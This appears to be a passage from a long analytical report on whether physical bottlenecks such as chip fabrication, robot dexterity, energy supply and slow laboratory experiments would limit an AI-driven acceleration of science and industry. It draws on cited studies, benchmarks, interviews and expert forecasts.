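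Laboratories also take time to build. The US Department of Energy is paying for one with 97 robots in Washington State, which Ginkgo expects to have running by 2030. Researchers can rent time in existing ones, and Ginkgo has offered runs from $39 each since March. A lack of robots therefore need not hold back small projects.

Most of the technologies in Cotra's definition of takeoff raise some questions that experiments can answer quickly and others that they can only answer slowly. For example, a robot can test in a few days whether a battery material stores more energy, but it takes much longer to find out whether the material will still work after ten years in a car. Autonomous laboratories could therefore soon produce many more promising candidates for batteries, solar cells and drugs than researchers do today, but finding out which of them last, or are safe, would still take nearly as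 long as it does now.

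## Chips, robots and factories

AI research can continue while a drug or a battery goes through years of testing, but it runs on chips, so a fixed stock of chips is one of the main reasons to doubt a software-only explosion. Making many more chips means building more factories.

### From a design to a data centre

Engineers designing an AI chip first decide how many multiplications it should do at once and how much memory it should have. They write the design as code, then spend much of the project simulating that code to catch mistakes. Engineers then use software to turn the code into a layout that sets the positions of billions of transistors and the wires between them. A factory prints the layout onto a disc of silicon, one layer at a time, in more than a thousand steps. Another plant cuts the disc into chips and packages each one with its memory.

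| Stage | Rough time | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Design and checking | 1 to 3 years | Thinking and computer simulation |
| Printing the first chips | 3 to 5 months | Process steps that have to happen in order |
| Packaging and testing | About 6 weeks | Machines and test time |
| Finding and fixing faults | Several months | A second trip through the factory, if the chip needs one |
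| Making enough to fill data centres | Many months | How many discs the factories can process |
| Building a new chip factory | 2 to 4 years | Construction and delivery of equipment |

The times for printing and packaging come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. The other times are typical of recent projects, though some projects go much faster. Google took its first AI chip, the TPU, from the start of design to its data centres in 15 months, partly because the first version to come back from the factory needed no corrections. But in 2024, too few of Nvidia's Blackwell chips worked, so the company had to change part of the printing pattern, which delayed large shipments.

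Suppose a chip takes two years to design and another year to reach customers in large numbers. If AI could design it instantly, the project would take one year instead of three. Better designs might also avoid a second manufacturing run, which would save several more months. Any further time savings would have to come from faster manufacturing.

A new chip design also improves only the chips that factories make after it. If a year's production equals half the chips already in use, a year of making only chips that are twice as powerful would double total computing power. A year of making the old design would raise it by 50%.

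How long it takes to build a factory depends heavily on where it is. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. In Japan, crews working around the clock put up a TSMC factory for older kinds of chip in less than two years. At least some of the gap must come from permits, labour and organisation, which AI could improve without new physics.

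### Chip design by AI

The most famous and most disputed case of AI chip design is a system, later called AlphaChip, that Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described in *Nature* in 2021. It places a chip's large blocks of memory one at a time and gets a score based on how long and crowded the wires are. The researchers reported that it took less than six hours to do work that took engineers months.

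In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt AlphaChip's method and found that older optimisation techniques often did better. Google replied that the team hadn't first trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated and let Google's paper stand. Google says it has used AlphaChip on several generations of TPU, and that in one of them the wires were about 6% shorter than in human experts' layouts. AlphaChip seems useful to Google, but outsiders can't rerun the comparison on Google's own designs, and it is still unclear whether it beats the best alternatives. It also handles only one step of the layout, and most of the checking happens elsewhere.

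AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score the changes, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found some unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, and engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked without them. Google's ordinary design tools found the same saving later in the process. AlphaEvolve did more for the chips Google already had. It made one key operation in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, and its improvements to scheduling freed 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres.

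More recent systems try to do the whole design. In 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word description into a complete layout for a small processor in 12 hours. A human team would take much longer, but the processor was far simpler than an AI chip. No factory could have made it, because the layout was for an imaginary manufacturing process that universities use for research.

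Chip design, like programming, suits AI because software, in this case a simulator, can check most of the work. Developing a new manufacturing process is more like chemistry, because engineers have to test a new material or way of etching by running silicon through real machines. They can often run just the few steps that matter for their question, which takes days or weeks instead of months, but some faults appear only in a finished chip, so finding them takes a full trial. If a process needs ten full trials in a row at four months each, the trials alone take more than three years.

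### The room left before physical limits

Improvements in chips matter less to an AI takeoff if software has more room to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) explains its estimates of how much room each has left, measured in effective computing power. The paper is a self-described rough note, and some of its steps are little more than guesses.

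Forethought estimates how much more efficient AI software could become by comparing AI with people. A human brain does roughly 10²⁴ calculations over a lifetime of learning, while Forethought assumes that training a future model about as capable as an expert would take 10²⁹. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore cut the computation needed by five powers of ten. Brains are probably far from the limit of efficiency, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution had to work with living cells. Forethought adds four to ten powers of ten for this, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

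The figure for chip technology has a firmer basis. Epoch AI estimated that today's kind of chip could become about 200 times as energy-efficient, or about two powers of ten. The ultimate limit for ordinary computing is set by Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If each calculation erases about ten bits, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. That leaves room for a little over six powers of ten of improvement, but anything beyond the first two would require a new kind of chip.

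Energy limits chip production. AI chips use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold. It also supposes that solar power on Earth could increase total energy use by about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would let chip production grow by about five powers of ten. The solar figure may be too high, since the physicist Damon Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would produce 6,000 terawatts, only about 330 times present energy use. Using his figure would reduce the total by nearly one power of ten.

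If hardware lags behind, software alone could still deliver about half of the total possible improvement. Forethought equates this with about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, compared with about two from chip technology and two more from chip production on Earth. At today's pace, progress would not reach any of these limits soon. Software's twelve powers of ten equal 40 doublings, which would take 15 years at 4.5 months each. Six powers of ten in chip technology would take about 40 years, because computing power per dollar doubles about every two years.

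Even if the limit is high, software may not be able to reach it without more chips. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion slows down after about three powers of ten, roughly one GPT-sized jump, and further acceleration requires better chips and new factories. AI would improve dramatically in a short time and then advance at a pace that depends partly on how fast factories can be built. The sceptical argument matters most for AI capability itself in this scenario.

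### Hands and touch

Robots already carry silicon wafers between the machines in a chip factory, but people build the factory and install and repair the machines. To replace those people, robots would need manual dexterity as well as intelligence.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and can tell apart textures that differ by a few nanometres. Inference Magazine compares this with two robot hands, one with 17 touch sensors and another, from the Chinese company Unitree, with 94. An average man can lift 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could hold 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand 4. Newer robot hands may well have narrowed these gaps. The number of sensors is also a crude measure, because a robot may need far fewer than 17,000 for most jobs.

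Cameras have replaced touch more often than roboticists expected. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a roboticist who set household challenges that he thought existing robots couldn't meet. He expected putting a key into a lock and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone, after people had demonstrated the tasks hundreds of times by remote control. Vision works when mistakes are visible, but it helps less when the fingers hide the object or when a tight bolt looks the same as a loose one.

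Hands with five fingers are also harder to control. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives July 2026 results for a humanoid with such hands. It unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in during only 36%. Its success rates for tying a rubbish bag, using a dustpan and handling a ziplock bag were between 32% and 44%. Robot arms with simple two-finger grippers reached 90% on precise insertion and 74% on general picking and placing. The tasks were different, so these results don't show how much the hands contributed to the humanoid's failures. Still, a factory designed for robots could use grippers and special tools wherever they are enough.

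Improving robot hardware is the kind of slow work that sceptics have in mind. The British research agency ARIA is funding new artificial muscles, and electronic skins that measure force, strain and temperature. According to Inference Magazine, AI could suggest materials and sensor positions, but a simulation would be a poor substitute for testing whether a skin survives a month of hard use.

One of the magazine's readers objected that robot hardware may already be good enough for many tasks. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, and a vastly superhuman AI should be at least as good at it. If so, much of what robots can't do today is a software problem, and a software explosion would help solve it. This seems right for tidying houses and moving parts, but it doesn't apply to work that even a skilled person couldn't do by controlling the same robot.

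### Language models as robot operators

Tests this autumn in which general-purpose language models operated robots seem to strengthen the reader's argument. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes tests on a simulated Unitree humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

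GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. The models did much worse at household chores. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

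The piano and abacus tasks mostly reward working out the right answer and then touching the right spot. The dishwasher and laundry tasks require a firm grip on awkward or floppy things, which is closer to what a technician does. The test ran entirely in a simulator, so it also leaves out worn joints, slippery surfaces that the simulator models inaccurately, and the consequences of breaking something.

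Tests on real robots show the same rapid improvement from a lower starting point. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models control a pair of robot arms. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts across 16 tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. XDOF repeats each task 30 times and can run all 480 trials in a day on six workstations, so feedback from real robots can be quite fast when the task takes only minutes.

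Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index, based on how often a system beats π0, an older robot-control model. The best system's odds of winning rose more than ninefold in three months, to 104 to 1, after growing 2.4-fold in the previous year. The change is less dramatic as a win rate, which rose from about 92% to 99% in those three months. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time also rose quickly, from 25% to 43%, on five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025. But robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

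How well a language model can operate a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. In earlier tests by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that developers had already trained for that robot. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, adds that language models take a long time between commands. This delay hardly matters when a robot is sorting parts, but it makes the model too slow to catch a slipping glass.

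The best-known factory result comes from Google DeepMind, which introduced its new robot model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

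This was a proof of concept for a single job. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that Google did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they took or whether the robots kept up with the line. If the 96% success rate is per bracket, a robot would fill a 20-bracket container without a mistake only 44% of the time. At one bracket a minute, someone would have to step in about every 25 minutes. That might still save labour, but a factory meant to run without people would need robots that fail far less often or can notice and correct their own mistakes.

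### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all the work of building and running factories, they could also build more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that this would create a feedback loop similar to the one in AI research, but that it would start later and run more slowly. Copying a trained AI onto a million chips is quick, while making a million humanoid robots takes years, even with a perfected design.

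Forethought expects people to do the physical work at first, wearing cameras and microphones while AI tells them what to do. It guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because the best workers produce up to twice as much as the average, the best firms about three times as much, and former office workers would roughly double the manual workforce. The estimate seems generous, because top firms often have better machines as well as better management, and AI advice can't supply the machines. In Active Site's laboratory trial, advice from language models helped beginners only modestly, although expert-level AI with a live camera might help much more.

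Robots would then gradually take over. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that fully automated factories could initially double it in about a year, and reaches this figure in two ways.

The first estimate is for factories. American manufacturers use about $2 of buildings and equipment for every $1 of value they add in a year, so they could double in about two years if they produced only more factories. AI management might cut this to a year or less. The second estimate is for a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night. It could do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for all these robots would lengthen this to between one and two years, and free design and management would shorten it again to about one year.

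Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Experience in other industries suggests that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three lasted a year each, the next three would take six months each, and so on. After about six years, the number of robots would have doubled 18 times, and the next doubling would take less than a week. The roughly five million industrial robots in use today would have become more than a trillion. Long before then, the supply of materials or political resistance might well have stopped the growth.

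Forethought's factory estimate treats all manufacturing as interchangeable, although a biscuit factory can't make machine tools. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, addresses this with American government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He calculates how fast the whole economy could grow without running short of any input, assuming that robots and AI do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything it makes.

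| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Robots in the world, most recent doubling | 6 years |
| Robots, early in an industrial explosion (Forethought) | About 1 year |
| Automated US economy, present technology (Binder) | 7 months |
| The same, allowing for construction delays and the cost of labour | About 1 year |
| The same without delays, but running on today's solar power | 17 months |
| Rats in good conditions | About 6 weeks |

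Energy is the tightest constraint in Binder's tables. Even if energy were free, the doubling time would fall only from seven months to between five and six, because machine tools and steel would become the next constraint.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that standard industrial data imply a doubling time of about a year. The data show what the machines could do if robots were as capable as workers, but not when robots will be that capable. Moorhouse interviewed Binder in the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). A reader who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

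An industrial explosion of this kind fits Cotra's slow view of takeoff, in which progress depends on factories. It is also a problem for sceptics, because a year is a short time in industry, and an economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after a decade.

### A power system that doubles in weeks

Binder then asked how much faster the energy supply could grow with better technology. A power system can't reproduce itself faster than its energy payback time, which is how long it must run to produce the energy that went into building it.

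Today's large silicon solar plants take about a year. Binder points out that most of a panel's mass helps it survive outdoors for decades, which is unnecessary if the power supply is doubling every few weeks or months. He therefore designed a system to last one year. A film a few hundred nanometres thick absorbs the light, thin layers keep out moisture, and iron-air batteries store energy for the night.

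A solar power system with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines takes 0.90 million joules to build per watt of steady output. A watt is one joule per second, so the system generates this much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of the energy used to build it goes into the wires and other electrical equipment, and about a sixth into the panels.

Building the aluminium smelters and other plants also takes energy, and materials spend time in each plant. Binder includes both in his final figures:

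| Design | Energy payback | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No power lines, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| No power lines, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km of lines, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km of lines, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Binder uses the energy that factories need today to make each material, so these results don't depend on unrealistic efficiency. Delays would also change them fairly little. Even if every transfer between plants took 12 days, the doubling time would still be about a month or less.

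A one-year lifetime avoids one of the slowest tests in physical technology, which is waiting decades to find out whether a panel will last 25 years. Replacing the whole system every year would use only about 3% of the energy it produces.

Other assumptions are more demanding. The design uses perovskite tandem solar cells, which companies don't yet make on a large scale. At 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's present energy use, it would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Binder replies that seawater contains plenty of iodine and that designs without caesium should be possible, though someone would have to develop them. The design also assumes abundant robot labour from the start, but Forethought expects the number of robots to double only about once a year at first.

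Construction today faces different limits. A typical American power project that began operating in 2023 had applied for its grid connection about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Buyers often wait two years or more for a large transformer, though making one takes far less time. These delays come mostly from queues, permits and a shortage of factory capacity. Plentiful robots and AI could relieve the shortage, and new factories could avoid the grid by using their own solar panels next to the site, as in two of Binder's designs. But governments would still determine how long permits take.

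Binder thinks that chips, robots and vehicles could hold back growth more than energy does, but says they are harder to analyse from first principles. Since 2023, the supply of AI chips has often depended on how many TSMC can package with their memory. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest layers, and it delivers about 50 a year, each with more than 100,000 parts. In Binder's tables, the equipment for computing pays for itself in only ten days, which would make it one of the least restrictive parts of the economy. But that figure is based on what the industry buys and sells, so it doesn't measure how long it takes to polish a mirror for one of ASML's machines or to train the people who install them.

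The energy supply could probably double in weeks only if robots and chips were already plentiful, and even then the economy would grow no faster than its slowest essential part. The doubling time also matters less than the time needed to get started. A system that began with one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and doubled every 16 days would match the world's present energy use in less than eight months. If it doubled once a month, it would take 14 months. Developing the solar cells and robots and building the first fully automated factories could easily take years longer than either.

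## What researchers say holds them back

Interviewers can check one consequence of the sceptical claim. If science faces the same obstacles as AI research, plus a need for physical intuition, then AI researchers and experimental scientists should both complain about slow or scarce experiments. The experimental scientists should also mention skills or senses that AI can't supply. Several teams have questioned one group or the other, but they asked different questions.

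### AI researchers with 900 times the help

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, each with that person's skills but thinking 30 times as fast, so that the company could do 900 times as much thinking. The company would get enough extra chips to run the copies, but its supply of chips for experiments and training would grow only at the usual rate.

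The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and then how much faster AI as a whole would progress. Some also estimated how much sooner experiments would finish if the copies designed them better.

| Researcher | One past project | AI progress overall | Gain from better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 to 3 times | 15% |
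| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | "still a boost" |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times at first, about 3 times over a decade's worth of progress | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times at first, 5 to 10 times over a decade's worth | 10% to 15% |

None of the five researchers expected overall progress to speed up by anything close to 900 times. Most said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments, and one said tasks were already queuing for chips. But they disagreed widely about how much this would matter. In the growth formula with equal weights, getting 2 times the research effort from 900 times the thinking corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and getting 20 times corresponds to about 0.93. Doubling research effort would be a modest acceleration, but a 20-fold increase would still transform the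 field.

Much of the disagreement was about whether better judgement in choosing experiments would help. One researcher thought competent people already choose almost as well as anyone could, because the results are so noisy. Another thought a few experiments are far more useful than the rest, so better choices could help enormously. They also disagreed about whether small experiments can replace large ones. For example, training on human ratings improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-1, so a company that tested it on a small model could have dropped the method.

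These answers don't settle whether a software loop would speed up, because the imagined copies never become more capable than the people they replace. Forethought also found the five researchers through its own professional contacts, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Strong hopes about the answer may also make researchers worse judges of it. One of the five was glad to hear that others expected a shortage of computing power, because "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying".

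Forecasters also expected software to accelerate more easily than hardware. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked how likely it was that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that the supply of chips was unlikely to accelerate greatly, and that improvements after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

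One of Forethought's interviewees did raise the physical world as a constraint, saying that a lack of real-world data severely limits robotics. Protein folding and the control of fusion reactors also need real-world checks, the researcher said, and these would be extremely slow relative to the amount of thinking available. The researcher suggested using that thinking to get physical feedback faster, in laboratories that might look quite different from the ones people work in. This researcher shares the sceptic's concern about slow experiments but doesn't appeal to intuition.

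### Scientists at the bench

For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 hands-on researchers, seven of them students, whose subjects included rat brains, fusion fuel, cancer cells, wild primates and robots that walk on volcanoes. The interviewers visited them at work where possible. Each researcher walked the interviewers through a typical task, explained where AI came in, and then sketched an ideal assistant.

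The researchers mostly used AI at their desks, for programming, planning and writing. Most of the 12 kept it out of their physical work, and the reason they gave most often was the consequences of a mistake. Exceptions included a primatologist who, while building equipment in the field, asked ChatGPT aloud which blade would cut acrylic.

One neuroscientist's laboratory spends six months acquiring and training rats and another three building the implants by hand. The surgery takes at least eight hours and can't be rehearsed at a much smaller scale, and if the rat dies, all that work is lost. Scientists who measure fusion fuel may get only ten chances at a measurement. Forethought's AI researchers had much less to fear from mistakes in their big experiments, because they remove most bugs in smaller ones first.

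Researchers often couldn't use AI in the lab. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks because they might carry contamination. A cell biologist carries laminated instructions that she can spray clean at the end of the day. A neuroscientist keeps phones away from his experiments in case their signals disturb the electrodes.

The interviewees also described knowledge that they didn't think AI could match:

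| Example | What the AI lacked |
|---|---|
| A roboticist couldn't explain in words how her robot was moving | A view of the robot |
| A primatologist can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight | Enough labelled pictures of those animals |
| A cell biologist plans her work around several rooms and machines | Knowledge of the laboratory's layout and timetable |
| A fusion scientist decides whether a measurement is good enough to keep | Experience of what usually goes wrong |
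| A scientist who drops a pipette replaces it and wonders whether her gloves are still clean | Hands, and a record of what has touched what |

Only the last example clearly requires manual skill. A video, more data or a floor plan would do much to solve the first three problems. Deciding whether to keep a measurement is closer to the judgement that language models lacked in LabBench. So the interviews support the claim that experimental scientists face an extra obstacle, but much of that obstacle is that nobody has given the AI the information it needs. Hou and colleagues think the gap reflects a poor fit between today's tools and physical work, and not necessarily a technical limit.

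Most of the scientists wanted AI to help with memory and attention. The cell biologist described a colleague who left an incubator door open, which ended an experiment and set the work back by weeks. She imagined a system that would notice the open door and sound an alarm in whichever room the scientist was in. Such a system could save more time than a brilliant hypothesis, and it would need no intuition about cells.

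Hou and colleagues interviewed 12 volunteers, who were probably friendlier to AI than most scientists, and never watched them at work. Most of the volunteers took "AI" to mean ChatGPT or something similar, and people find it hard to judge help they have never seen. One interviewee's laboratory had considered automating the delicate placement of organoids (tiny lumps of lab-grown tissue) under a microscope, but decided that a person was more reliable, partly because so many small things go wrong in a busy room. A sealed machine would avoid some of those accidents. The interviewee added that some tasks come up only once, so a special machine for them isn't worth building. That is a good argument against today's specialised robots, but a weaker one against a general-purpose robot.

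Some of the missing connections between AI agents and lab equipment are now being built. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduced a common way for agents to operate microscopes, robotic arms and other instruments. The company says the standard cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes, and that agents can recover from some hardware errors without help. It works with any device that has a programmable interface, which includes many microscopes but not hand tools such as tweezers.

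### A growing queue of untested ideas

Larger surveys show the same split between desk work and lab work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists. The scientists worked in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026).

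Nearly half of the scientists said they used AI every day. On average, they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 45-hour week, that saving would allow about 18% more work. But Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced.

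About 44% of the scientists said in the survey that their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. These results fit the sceptical claim, but whenever one stage of a process speeds up, work piles up in front of the next, even if that stage is no slower than before. One of the AI researchers described the same kind of queue for chips.

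A longer queue helps somewhat, because a scientist with a hundred ideas can test the best ten, if they can tell which ones those are. But each test still takes just as long, and laboratories can't easily add capacity. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

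The survey probably overrepresents keen users, since the team recruited through online panels. Scientists may also misjudge how much time they save. METR (2026) notes that participants in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. An error that large would exceed the entire seven-hour saving. Today's tools are much better, but the surveys can't show how much of the reported saving is real. The answers about where work is piling up seem more trustworthy, because a scientist can see a backlog without imagining how the week would have gone without AI.

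Usage records avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), adds that the team surveyed 528 researchers and used a language model to rate how well AI could do each research task. Scientists hardly used Claude for the lowest-rated fifth of tasks, which includes most physical ones. This is unsurprising, because the records come from a chatbot and a coding tool and wouldn't show a scientist using another company's robot.

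Anthropic's economic scenarios are more informative. With present abilities, AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every non-physical step, output in those fields could rise 15- or 16-fold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. By Amdahl's law, a 16-fold ceiling means that physical steps take up about 6% of the work, and the ceiling falls quickly as that share grows. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. They also assume that physical steps stay at today's speed, though autonomous laboratories are meant to make them faster.

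OpenAI has also studied its own users. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. In an accompanying survey, 98% expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. But that figure would include anyone expecting an increase, whether 5% or fiftyfold, and all the respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

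*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) considers a similar question to Forethought's, but for science in general instead of AI research. It supposes that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task they can do on a computer. It argues that the harder constraints would then be choosing what to pursue, getting physical evidence and validating results, along with trust and institutional authority. It exempts most of mathematics, because the whole process can stay inside a computer. The list is plausible, but the essay gives no numbers, so we can't tell from it whether science would speed up twofold or twentyfold. A cheap way to start estimating this would be to ask chemists and biologists how long their last project would have taken with 900 times as much thinking and a staff of skilled technicians.

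### Forecasts of physical progress

Forecasting surveys come at the question from the other end, by asking about results. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced a panel of 339 experts who make regular predictions about AI. In the summer of 2026 the panel considered what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median answers:

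| Outcome | Recent figure | After slow AI progress | After rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

Even the rapid scenario is far from a takeoff. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. The 16-year rise that the experts expect by 2100 with rapid AI would take the same length of time, so progress would be only slightly faster. Amodei's century of biology in a decade would presumably do much more. However, life expectancy and deaths from the three diseases are poor measures of how fast laboratories invent things. Life expectancy also depends on how people live and what care they can afford, and many forecasters blamed deaths from the three diseases more on poverty and weak health systems than on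 a lack of treatments.

Economic forecasts have a similar weakness, but they are low. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, which would double them in about 14 years, compared with about one year for Binder's automated economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes another survey, whose rapid scenario has AI surpassing people at many physical tasks as well as mental ones. The experts still forecast growth of only about 4%. Either they think the remaining tasks would hold back growth, or they expect delays that have little to do with manual skill.

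In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the capacity of the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That is a doubling about every four and a half years, and there is no sign in the forecast of robots speeding up construction before 2030.

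The same experts have been too cautious about software. They predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. They aren't necessarily underestimating construction or medicine too. Their data-centre forecast is within the International Energy Agency's range, and they may know more about buildings than about benchmarks. Nobody will be able to check most of their physical forecasts for years.
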